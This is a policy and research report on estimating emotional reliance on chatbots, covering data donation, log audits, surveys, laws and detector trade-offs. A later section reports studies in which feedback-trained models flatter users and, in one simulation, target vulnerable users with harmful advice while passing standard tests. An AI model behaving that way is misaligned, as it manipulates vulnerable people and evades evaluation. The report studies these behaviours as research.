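People can misremember or misreport how they use a chatbot, and their chat logs can help correct these errors. In a data donation study, users give researchers their chats, usually along with answers to a survey. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, and 237 of them (21%) also donated logs. A browser extension exported the chats on donors' own computers, where they could remove sensitive passages before uploading them. The donors supplied 464,687 messages,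 an average of nearly 2,000 each.

The study shows how much an estimate can depend on the evidence used. Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with one. Among the donors, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship.

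These results are compatible, since someone who mainly wants entertainment can also think of a character as a friend. But none of the three figures measures emotional reliance. The last one also has a low threshold, because donors supplied about 20 conversations each and one was enough to count. Some of those conversations were role-play.

People who donate logs aren't typical users. The supplement to the journal version of the study, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, compares the 237 donors with the other participants. Participants were more likely to donate if they had used chatbots for longer, were single, disclosed more to chatbots, or had lower well-being. The supplement's text describes donors as more intensive users, but in its regression, more intensive users were less likely to donate, with other factors held constant.

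Even a moderate difference in willingness to donate logs can distort a prevalence estimate. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 companion-app users (5%) rely on the app emotionally, and that 20% of the other 950 donate their logs. If 40% of the reliant users donate, they make up 9.5% of the donors. If only 10% of them donate, they make up 2.6%.

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this with a Heckman model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and adjusts the analysis of the logs accordingly. But the equation in the supplement estimates that chance only from length of use, gender, age and relationship status, and length of use was no longer a statistically significant predictor. The equation also leaves out self-disclosure, intensity of use and well-being, all of which predicted donation, so some of the bias probably remains.

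A future study could offer randomly chosen people either a small or a large payment for their chat logs. If the large payment brought in more donors, and their chats differed from those of people who accepted the small one, researchers would have some idea of what the chats of people who still refused might look like.

Donated logs are most useful for checking other evidence. Researchers could ask everyone they interview in a two-phase survey to donate their chats, then check whether the people who say they need a chatbot every night actually use it every night. Participants could also donate logs from every chatbot they use, which no single company can provide.

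### Auditing a company's logs

An independent audit could include people who would never donate their chats, because the company already holds those chats. Outside researchers would choose the sample and judge the results, and the company would only provide access.

Suppose a company's classifier flags 1,500 of a million weekly users as emotionally reliant. Auditors randomly sample 500 flagged users and 5,000 unflagged ones, remove the flags and shuffle the histories, so that the two clinicians who review them don't know how the classifier labelled each person. The clinicians read several months of each person's chats to see whether that person regularly needs emotional support from the chatbot.

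If the clinicians confirm 300 of the 500 flagged users, about 900 of the 1,500 are true cases. If they find one case among the 5,000 unflagged users, that person represents about 200 users the classifier missed. The estimated total is then 1,100, or 0.11% of users. If the auditors published the error rates, other people could correct the company's later estimates too. As in the two-phase survey, the auditors could get a more precise result by oversampling people the classifier almost flagged.

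If two clinicians each spent half an hour on every history, auditing the 5,500 histories would take 5,500 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Summaries written by language models could save time, but they might leave out the same signs the classifier missed, so the clinicians would still need to read some histories in full.

Clinicians who only read chats can't see how someone copes without the chatbot, so the auditors should also invite a random sample of the same users to complete a survey, and ask permission to link their answers to their chats. Most would probably not reply, but the auditors could check whether the classifier had flagged more of the people who replied than of those who didn't, and weight the answers accordingly. *Using administrative register data for adjusting non-response bias* describes a similar adjustment, based on official registers, to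 a Finnish gambling survey with a response rate of 36.2%.

#### Privacy

An audit like this would let strangers read some of users' most private messages. Asking every user's permission first would be more respectful, but the sample would have the same bias as a data donation study. In Anthropic's pilot, Claude answered outside researchers' questions about chats. This protects users better, but the researchers can't check whether Claude interpreted the chats correctly.

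A reasonable compromise would be to remove names and other identifying details, have the clinicians work on a secure system from which they can't copy anything, and publish only totals. The auditors would need to decide in advance what to do if they found someone in immediate danger. Survey invitations should go to both flagged and unflagged users, so that receiving one doesn't reveal whether the recipient was flagged.

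#### The company's interests

A company that faces lawsuits over its chatbot has good reason to prefer a low estimate. It could get one without falsifying data by defining emotional reliance narrowly or by counting users over a single week. It could also decline to publish a high estimate.

To prevent this, the auditors should publish their definition and analysis plan before they see any data, and their contract should let them publish the result whatever it is. Sturgis and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, and the Gambling Commission had a team with no role in its survey carry out the research. The auditors could also keep a set of rated histories, with the users' permission, and test each new version of the classifier on them, so that nobody mistakes the effect of a new version for a change in users' behaviour.

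#### People who use several chatbots

If audits at two companies each found 2,000 reliant users, the total could be anywhere from 2,000 to 4,000 people, depending on how many were counted twice. Both companies might also miss someone who talked to one chatbot on weeknights and the other at weekends, because neither log would show a nightly habit. The linked survey could address both problems by asking people about every chatbot they use. This would be safer than having companies match accounts by email address, which would create a list of vulnerable people.

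### Following the same people

Suppose researchers survey 20,000 people in March and find that 100 of them, or 0.5%, rely emotionally on a chatbot. In September they survey the same people and again find 100. If all 100 are the same people, reliance is rare but lasting. If only 40 are the same, then 160 people (0.8%) were reliant in at least one survey, but only 40 (0.2%) were reliant in both. If the researchers had surveyed a separate sample each time, they would have found 0.5% twice in either case and couldn't have told the two apart.

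Surveying the same people every three months for a year or two would show how long reliance usually lasts and how often it returns. It would also show whether loneliness or depression came before or after the reliance, although the order alone wouldn't prove that one caused the other. If a company retired a popular model or had a long outage during the study, the researchers could compare people's sleep and distress before and after. They could then measure directly how hard people find it to go without the chatbot, instead of relying on people's predictions.

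Questionnaire errors can look like recovery. Someone who carelessly ticks "yes" in March will often tick something else in September, and someone near the cutoff may score above it only because of one bad week. Researchers should therefore interview anyone who screens positive, and interview them again in later rounds even if they then screen negative.

People also drop out, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. The year-long survey of Character.AI users, for example, lost more than half of its participants. Sturgis and colleagues note that people who use the internet often and are comfortable with technology are less likely to leave online panels. A long-running panel could therefore end up with too many heavy chatbot users, and reliance would seem to rise even if nobody's habits had changed. Regularly adding new, randomly chosen members would help reveal this.

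Repeated questions can also change people's answers or even their behaviour. If researchers ask Nadia every three months whether she has turned down friends to stay in with a chatbot, she may begin to notice the times she has done so. Comparing long-standing members with new ones would also help detect this.

### Choosing a design

If a government could pay for only one study, it should choose the two-phase survey. This design covers people who use several chatbots, doesn't need any company's cooperation, and lets researchers measure the questionnaire's errors. A few questions added to a national health survey could provide the first phase cheaply. The Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey already asks participants whether researchers may contact them again, so a team could use its records to draw a random sample of people with a rare experience.

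The costs in the table use the 2011 American prices, so they are more useful for comparing the designs than for setting a budget.

| Design | What it can estimate | What it can't estimate | Cost | Main bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-phase probability survey of 19,000 people | Emotional use and attachment, and changes in them | Emotional reliance, unless researchers know the questionnaire's error rates | About $190,000 online | Who responds, and careless or concealed answers |
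| Two-phase survey of 20,000 people | Prevalence of emotional reliance and harmful dependence across all chatbots | Precise rates for small groups, or whether chatbots caused the reliance | About $490,000, and more with clinicians | Refusal of the interview, and concealment from the interviewer |
| Data donation | How donors use chatbots, and how accurate their survey answers are | Prevalence among all users | Modest, mainly payments to donors and analysis | Who donates |
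| Independent audit of logs | Share of one service's users whose chats show reliance, and the classifier's error rates | Reliance that users never put into words, or that they spread over several services | High, with thousands of hours of clinicians' time | Cases among unflagged users that a small sample misses |
| Audit linked to a survey | Whether users whose chats show reliance also struggle without the chatbot | Prevalence among people who use other services | Higher than for the audit alone | Who agrees to the survey and the link |
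| Repeated follow-up | How long reliance lasts, and how many new cases appear | Whether chatbots caused the reliance | About the cost of another survey for each round | Who drops out, and the effect of repeated questions |

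## Which policy decisions depend on the number?

Legislators can require a chatbot to give suicidal users a hotline number without knowing how many people rely on chatbots emotionally. But they need an estimate before limiting companion features for every adult, since a limit could do more harm than good if very few people are dependent. They also need one to decide how much treatment to pay for.

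Official documents already quote some of the published figures, sometimes to support claims that go beyond what the figures measure. The main American laws and bills won't produce better figures, because none of them requires companies to count users who rely emotionally on a chatbot.

### How official documents use the estimates

The International AI Safety Report summarises research for governments and makes no policy recommendations. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that some users have developed "pathological emotional dependence" on chatbots or are at risk of it. Their first evidence is OpenAI's 0.15%, which they correctly describe as a share of weekly users with possible signs of heightened attachment. But they then define emotional dependence as involving craving, unhealthy submission and patterns such as self-deception, which is close to harmful dependence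 on the four rungs. OpenAI didn't report how many of the flagged users would meet such a definition.

Bengio and colleagues also convert OpenAI's 0.07%, the share of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, into about 490,000 people, assuming 700 million weekly users. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on children's use of chatbots, assumes 800 million and puts the same group at roughly 560,000. With the 900 million that ChatGPT had by February 2026, the total would be 630,000. All three totals apply a single measurement of the share to different user counts, so the increase of more than a quarter is not evidence that the problem has grown.

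The 560,000 figure includes users of all ages, so it doesn't show how many children are affected. The committee's analysis cites the figure in a passage on "chatbot psychosis", though it adds that experts stop short of saying chatbots cause psychosis. It also reports that roughly half of teenagers use companion chatbots and that 11% do so daily, but these figures don't measure reliance.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a parallel bill acknowledges that the full effects of turning to AI for human connection are unknown. But it also says that many studies point to the "addictive nature" of these chatbots, although a 2026 review of 12 studies found that none had established a distinct addiction. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) is more careful. It mentions that some companion apps report tens of millions of active users, but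 only to show their popularity, and it calls the risks "underexplored".

### What companies have to measure

| Measure | Status | Who it covers | What companies must measure or report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 243 | In force, with reports due from July 2027 | All users, with extra rules for minors | Suicidal thoughts, and the number of crisis referrals |
| California's SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026, with most duties starting in July 2027 | Minors | Results of any evaluations of harm to children |
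| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | All users | No count, but companies must detect suicidal thoughts |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Opened in September 2025 | Minors | How they measure and monitor harm |
| GUARD Act | Approved by a US Senate committee in April 2026 | Minors, with disclosures for everyone | Nothing about reliance |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force since July 2026 | Users of services for sustained emotional interaction | Signs of distress, and excessive use |

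#### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, these can include general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service.

The number of referrals won't show how many people were in crisis. A distressed user who receives the hotline number on ten nights adds ten to the total, and a novelist testing a sad scene might add another. A company that improves its detection will report more referrals even if fewer of its users are suicidal. The law also limits the report to a list of items that doesn't include the number of users, so a company that reports 50,000 referrals could have half a million users or a hundred million.

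Companies must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the Daily Journal notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments also replaced third-party audits with self-reporting. If the legislature also required companies to report how many different people they referred and how many monthly users they had, anyone could calculate the share of users referred, though that share would still describe suicidal thoughts rather than reliance.

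SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, addresses emotional reliance more directly. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support, but doesn't define reliance (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). Because the rule concerns what chatbots tell children, a company could comply even if thousands of children relied on its chatbot, as long as the chatbot hadn't encouraged them to.

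The law requires independent audits of whether companies have followed the rules, but not of how many children rely on their chatbots. The version that the Assembly committee considered in July would have made companies assess risks using data from actual use, and would have let qualified researchers study anonymised audit data. Neither provision is in the version the governor signed, so the legislature gave up its best chance of getting an estimate.

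#### New York and the federal government

New York's law requires companies to remind users repeatedly that they aren't talking to a person, and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails*. WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the governor wrote to AI companies when the law took effect. In June 2026 the legislature sent the governor a stricter bill for minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). That bill targets chatbots that urge minors to keep secrets or isolate themselves, according to the New York State Senate's text. Like SB 1119, it regulates the chatbot's behaviour, which officials can test without knowing how many users rely emotionally on chatbots.

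The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has asked the most relevant questions. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers. The orders don't set a common definition of reliance, so the answers may not be comparable. They may also take a long time to reach the public. The commission sent similar orders to social media companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

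The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors. A Senate committee voted unanimously to send it to the full Senate (Office of Senator Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Like other pending bills, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027. The House passed its own package on children's online safety in June, but the two chambers disagree (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). A Senate committee later approved four competing proposals, and several senators have called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

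The SAFE KIDS Act, a Senate bill, explicitly responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) quotes the sponsor's concern about "unhealthy emotional dependence".

#### China

China's rules, which five government departments published in April 2026, come closest to requiring companies to look for emotional reliance. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* lists emotional dependency among the risks the rules address. Companies must identify signs of emotional distress, intervene in crises and limit excessive use, according to CADE's *China introduces rules for AI companion services and emotional interaction*.

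To comply, a company has to decide what counts as distress and how much use is too much. But neither distress nor heavy use shows that someone needs the chatbot to cope. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in its analysis of the draft that the burden would depend on whether the rules covered only companions or nearly all chatbots. The rules exclude customer service, workplace and education tools. This scope also matters for measurement, because someone might rely emotionally on an assistant sold for office work.

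### Rules that make sense at any prevalence

A crisis referral takes very little time to read. Suppose that only one referral in a thousand helps someone through a crisis, and that the other 999 people each lose ten seconds reading a message they didn't need. Together they lose less than three hours. Helping that one person would justify the lost time whether 0.01% or 10% of users relied on the chatbot, and many of the people referrals help won't be reliant at all.

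Many rules for minors don't depend on this number. One documented case is enough to justify requiring companies to stop their chatbots from discussing sex with children or telling them to hide their conversations from their parents, because children lose nothing of value under such a rule.

Time limits and bans are harder to justify this way because they restrict every child. SB 1119 sets a default limit of two hours a day, which a parent can change. The GUARD Act's ban is much broader, and The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the bill's language too broad. Legislators may still choose caution with children, who are less able to judge the risks. But whether a ban does more good than harm depends partly on how many children it would protect and how many would lose something useful.

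Rules for minors can also affect adults. Under SB 1119, a company must either determine users' ages or give everyone the children's protections. In the second case, an adult would be limited to two hours a day until the company knew they weren't a child.

### When would a limit on adults be worth it?

Suppose a government is considering a daily limit on companion features for all adults. Each harmfully dependent user gains a benefit *B*, perhaps because they sleep more and see their friends again. Every other user loses a smaller amount *b*. If the prevalence of harmful dependence is *p* and there are *N* users, the limit does more good than harm when

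p × N × B > (1 − p) × N × b

which simplifies to

p > b ÷ (B + b)

If *B* is 200 times *b*, the break-even prevalence is 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5%. The ratio of 200 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured *B* or *b*. The table shows how much the break-even prevalence changes with the ratio.

| Benefit to a dependent user, compared with the cost to another user | Break-even prevalence |
| --- | --- |
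| 20 times | 4.8% |
| 50 times | 2.0% |
| 200 times | 0.5% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

The published estimates fall on both sides of 0.5%. If everyone in OpenAI's 0.15% were harmfully dependent, then among a million users, 1,500 would gain 200 units each, or 300,000 in total, while the other 998,500 would lose one unit each. The limit would do more harm than good. In the Elon survey, 2.9% of adult internet users used chatbots daily and strongly agreed that they would feel a personal loss without AI. If the same share of chatbot users were harmfully dependent, the gain would be 5.8 million units, well above the loss of 971,000. Neither figure measures harmful dependence, so a government can't use either to settle the question.

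Prevalence should be calculated among the users who would notice the limit. If only 100,000 of the million users ever use companion features, the other 900,000 lose nothing. If all 1,500 dependent users are among those 100,000, the prevalence is 1.5%, and the limit is worthwhile after all. This is one reason a rule might make sense for a companion app but not for a general-purpose chatbot.

A measure aimed only at users flagged as dependent needs much less evidence about prevalence. Suppose a company suggests a break only to people its classifier flags, and one flag in three is correct. The suggestion is worthwhile if a dependent user gains more than twice what a wrongly flagged user loses. Governments that are unsure of the prevalence should therefore try targeted measures before general limits, provided companies can identify dependent users without intruding too much on people's privacy.

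#### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation uses averages, which can hide people to whom the chatbot matters a great deal. One respondent to the Elon survey, isolated by poor health, relied on AI for social contact. If 2% of non-dependent users are in a similar position and lose 50 times as much as the rest, the average loss roughly doubles, and the break-even prevalence rises from 0.5% to about 1%.

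The formula also assumes that every dependent user benefits from the limit. Some might switch to another chatbot, and others might be worse off, as some people seem to have been when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. But a limit might also prevent people from becoming dependent, and the formula doesn't count that benefit.

Finally, adding up gains and losses ignores rights. Many people think adults should be free to talk to a chatbot all evening even if a limit would improve average well-being. Others would say no amount of convenience for a million people can outweigh one preventable death.

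### A small share of a billion users

Supporters of quick action often argue from individual cases. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a co-author of SB 1119, said that what happened to Raine "is not an edge case; it is a warning" (Office of Assemblymember Wicks, 2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal called the GUARD Act's subject "a matter of life or death" (Office of Senator Blumenthal).

Even if only 0.15% of a billion users were harmfully dependent, that would be 1.5 million people. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may produce ineffective or harmful policies, but waiting for better evidence may leave people unprotected. And since the companies hold most of the data, a government that refuses to act without evidence gives them a reason not to share it.

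Critics worry that legislators will act on figures that don't measure what they seem to. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns against "moral panic" and blanket bans. Ambrose, who writes for a technology policy think tank, prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. According to the Assembly committee's own analysis, companion chatbots can comfort people during stress, bereavement or illness, often alongside human relationships. A rule based on an inflated estimate could take away that comfort. For example, a legislator who mistook Elon's 27% for the prevalence of dependence would approve a limit even if it helped each dependent user only three times as much as it harmed each other user.

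Whether the percentage or the total number of people who rely emotionally on chatbots matters more depends on whom a policy burdens. If a rule inconveniences every user, its benefits and harms both grow in proportion to the number of users, so that number doesn't affect whether the rule does more good than harm. A limit that does net harm among a million people will do a thousand times as much among a billion, if the prevalence is the same.

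The total number of people who rely emotionally on a chatbot matters when the cost of a safeguard is mostly fixed. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million to build and doesn't bother other users. If it helped 0.15% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, or 1.35 million people, it would cost about $7 for each person helped. On an app with 100,000 users and the same prevalence, it would cost about $67,000 per person. A large total is therefore a good argument for making large companies build safeguards, but a poor one for limiting everyone's use.

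California's SB 1119 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its audits until 2032. Small businesses run many companion apps, so the exemption may cover some of the services where reliance is most common.

Treatment budgets depend on the total too. In a country with 50 million adults, a prevalence of 0.15% would mean 75,000 harmfully dependent people, and 3% would mean 1.5 million. If one in ten sought help each year and a therapist could treat 50 people a year, the country would need 150 therapists in the first case and 3,000 in the second. It could probably find 150 by training some of the therapists who already treat gambling or gaming problems, but 3,000 would require a new service.

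A health ministry could start with a few clinics and expand them if their waiting lists grew. The lists would leave out people who never seek help, but the ministry would waste little money if demand was low. A legislature that wanted to limit adults' use before it had a good estimate could give the limit an expiry date and require an independent count before renewing it.

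## How does the number bear on training chatbots?

Laws can limit how long people use a chatbot, but the company that trains it largely decides how it replies. Some training decisions don't depend on how many people rely on chatbots emotionally. For example, a company loses nothing by training a chatbot never to tell a user that it understands her better than her sister does. But the company needs an estimate before it makes the chatbot less warm with everyone or builds a detector to identify users who may be reliant.

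### How approval can reward reliance

A company first trains a language model to predict text, then adjusts it to give replies that people like. Usually the company collects ratings of replies and trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict those ratings. The company then adjusts the chatbot to make replies with high predicted ratings more likely. It can also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give, which cost nothing to collect.

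Suppose Nadia tells a chatbot after a late shift that nobody else would understand her. It could sympathise and ask whether she could ring her sister tomorrow, or it could agree that nobody else would understand and promise always to be there. If people in her position give the second kind of reply more thumbs up, training on those ratings will make it more common, even if nobody at the company wants that. Nadia rates a reply within minutes, so her rating can't reflect the loss of friendships that fade over months.

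Sharma and colleagues found signs of this problem in more than 500,000 rated chats with Claude. They looked for conversations in which Claude could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming that neighbours were spying on them, ruling that a partner was "toxic", or scripting their messages to an ex word for word. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions got a larger share of thumbs up than the average chat. The share was above average even when users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's words or moral verdicts against their own values, probably because many said they regretted it.

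This is only indirect evidence about reliance. Conversations with the potential to distort were more common among users who showed more severe reliance, but that potential isn't the same as reliance. And because people rated whole conversations, we don't know whether they would have preferred a different reply.

A preference model could in principle correct for users' short-sighted ratings. To test this, Sharma and colleagues took 360 invented prompts that were likely to elicit distorting replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies then picked the best reply from larger and larger sets. If it penalised distorting replies, it should have picked them less often as the sets grew, but their share hardly changed. The preference model therefore did little to prevent distorting replies, though raw thumbs-up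 ratings might be worse. The result is rough because the language model that judged the replies sometimes classified nearly identical ones differently.

Experiments on flattery show more directly that the same chatbot behavior can raise both users' approval and their willingness to return. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. Those who got the flattering version rated its replies more highly, and their stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions was 13% higher. An experiment with imaginary conflicts also found a 13% difference in this likelihood.

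The comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery. Cheng and colleagues instructed the other version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and few people would be eager to use that version again. The title also overstates what the experiments measured. Someone who intends to use a chatbot again after one conversation may have found it useful without needing it.

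### How a good average can hide harm

Suppose a company tests a more affectionate chatbot. It raises most users' well-being by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, but 0.15% of users become dependent on it and lose 5 points each. Average well-being still rises by 0.09 points, so the company would probably call the change a success. If 3% of users became dependent, the average would fall by 0.05 points and the company might notice the harm.

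A chatbot could also learn to treat vulnerable users differently from everyone else. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this in a simulation. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, a user told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement to give in. Descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist.

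After training, the chatbot encouraged the 2% to give in but gave the other 98% appropriate advice. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, because those tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful replies. The targeting also occurred when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

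The simulation doesn't show that commercial chatbots do this. Williams and colleagues chose how the vulnerable users would rate replies, and real users may rate them less consistently. But real users do leave cues. Nadia's chat history would show that she writes late at night, has quarrelled with her sister and panics during outages.

Some later evidence comes from real products. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because it flattered users too much. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which might have weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. Users had seemed to like the update in early tests. Sharma and colleagues later found that many real users approve of replies that could mislead them, which Williams and colleagues had only assumed. Neither case shows a chatbot singling out vulnerable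 people, but both make it riskier to judge a new version by its average rating.

### What OpenAI's test measures

In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It also introduced a test for emotional reliance, in which a language model checks whether the chatbot's replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the results. (A system card is a company's description of a model and its safety tests.) The August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507, meaning about half of its replies were acceptable. The October version scored 0.976.

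OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The August version's score therefore doesn't mean that half of ChatGPT's replies encouraged dependence. It also doesn't measure how many users were dependent, because the test grades only the chatbot's replies.

OpenAI made the test part of its standard safety review before each release, according to its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). In that document, published two weeks after the first, the August version of GPT-5 scored 0.688 and the October version 0.986. The August model's failure rate was 49% in the first document and 31% in the second, although the model was the same, so scores can be reliably compared only within one document.

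OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) reports two other versions of the test. In the first, a language model plays a difficult user over a long conversation, and the score is the share of the chatbot's messages that follow the rules. The second applies stricter rules for users under 18. For example, the chatbot must not role-play romance with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

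| Published | Test | Earlier model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Difficult chats | GPT-5 (August): 0.507 | GPT-5 (October): 0.976 |
| November 2025 | Difficult chats | GPT-5 (October): 0.986 | GPT-5.1 Instant: 0.945 |
| December 2025 | Difficult chats | GPT-5.1 Instant: 0.945 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant: 0.938 |
| August 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.5 Instant (June): 0.989 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.961 |
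| August 2026 | Rules for under-18s | GPT-5.5 Instant (June): 0.937 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.921 |

Most of the improvement came in October 2025, and the later models in the table score slightly lower than the ones they replaced. The two differences from August 2026 could be due to chance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September, reports an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among under-18s. It also states that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age.

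A better score doesn't always mean fewer bad replies in daily use. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a version that reasons before it answers, scored 0.785 on the difficult chats, compared with 0.812 for its predecessor. But when OpenAI tried both on real users, the newer model gave fewer undesirable replies about emotional reliance, and the company had high statistical confidence in that result. The two measures can differ because the test consists mostly of very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models.

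In daily use, bad replies are so rare that small trials measure them imprecisely, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose a company tries a new model on 200,000 people, 300 of whom (0.15%) are strongly attached to the chatbot. If the old model would have given 5% of those 300 a harmful reply over the same period, about 15 people would have received one. If the new model gave 10 people one, the drop could easily be due to chance.

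### Whom would a detector flag?

A company could train its chatbot to respond differently to users who seem reliant. It would need a detector, and the detector's usefulness would depend heavily on how common reliance is.

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, about as many as ChatGPT, and 0.15% of them, or 1.8 million, rely on it emotionally. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% would flag 1.44 million of them and miss 360,000. If its specificity is 99%, it would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 1,198 million users, or about 12 million people, so only about 11% of the users it flags would actually rely on the chatbot emotionally.

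The same detector does much better if reliance is more common:

| True prevalence | Reliant users flagged | Other users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15% | 1.4 million | 12.0 million | 11% |
| 0.5% | 4.8 million | 11.9 million | 29% |
| 3% | 28.8 million | 11.6 million | 71% |

OpenAI's classifier must be more specific than the detector in the example, since it flagged only 0.15% of users. If the example detector ran every week and its mistakes were random, it would wrongly flag about 41% of ordinary users at least once in a year.

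Whether 12 million false alarms matter depends on how the chatbot responds to a flag. It might respond lightly, by asking who else the user could talk to, or strongly, by ending a romantic role-play or refusing further emotional conversation that day. The company could reserve the strong response for users flagged by a stricter detector. With a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 99.99%, that detector would flag 540,000 reliant users and 120,000 others, so 82% of its flags would be right.

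Suppose a light response benefits a reliant user by 20 units and harms anyone else by 1 unit, while a strong response benefits a reliant user by 100 units and harms anyone else by 50. These invented values show how the two responses compare when 0.15% of users are reliant.

| Policy | Total benefit | Total cost | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light response to every flag | 29 million | 12 million | +17 million |
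| Strong response to every flag | 144 million | 599 million | −455 million |
| Strong response to the stricter detector's flags only | 54 million | 6 million | +48 million |
| Strong response to those flags, light response to the rest | 72 million | 18 million | +54 million |

On these numbers, the worst policy is to respond strongly to everyone the broad detector flags, even though it helps the most reliant users. At a prevalence of 3%, the same policy would do 2.9 billion units of good and 582 million units of harm. A company that overestimated prevalence could therefore adopt a policy that hurt millions of people who had no problem.

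The table is based on the assumption that a strong response helps. If refusing to talk leaves a reliant user with no one to talk to, it could do more harm than good, even with a perfect detector. A company should test the response in a trial before deciding which users should get it.

OpenAI already uses a graded approach for more acute dangers. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry earlier warning signs into later chats, so that ChatGPT can respond more cautiously when the risk is serious. When OpenAI tested the notes in ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and violence, but not emotional reliance.

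Similar notes could help a detector recognise a nightly habit. But reliance usually builds up over months, while someone at risk of suicide may be in danger within hours. To detect reliance, a company would have to keep notes on far more people for far longer, and most of those people would never have had a problem.

### Would a colder chatbot help?

A company does not need to identify which users rely emotionally on its chatbot if it changes how the chatbot treats everyone. The simplest change would be to make the chatbot less warm. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer versions of a chatbot made people somewhat more attached.

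The objection to making chatbots colder is that most people who find comfort in one don't rely on it, and they would lose some of that comfort. The Danish search of psychiatric records found patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed to help, such as easing loneliness. The protests over GPT-4o show that some users experience a change in a chatbot's personality as a loss. If 10% of users seek emotional support, as Pew found among American adults, and 0.15% are reliant, a colder chatbot would affect about 66 other people who seek support for every reliant user. If 3% were reliant, it would affect only two or three.

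The usual reply is that a chatbot can be warm and still encourage people to see their friends. When Nadia writes after a bad shift, it can tell her that the night sounds awful, keep talking about it as long as she likes, and ask whether her sister knows how hard work has been. That message is no colder than one that promises always to be there. OpenAI's rules for teenagers similarly tell the model to encourage contact with parents, teachers and other trusted people when a teenager seems to need support.

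Some experimental evidence suggests that companies can reduce flattery and still keep a friendly tone. The version of the flattery study in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. One of the three experiments varied both what the chatbot said and how warmly it said it. People who read flattering replies, which took their side, were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise, but a warm tone made no significant difference to either.

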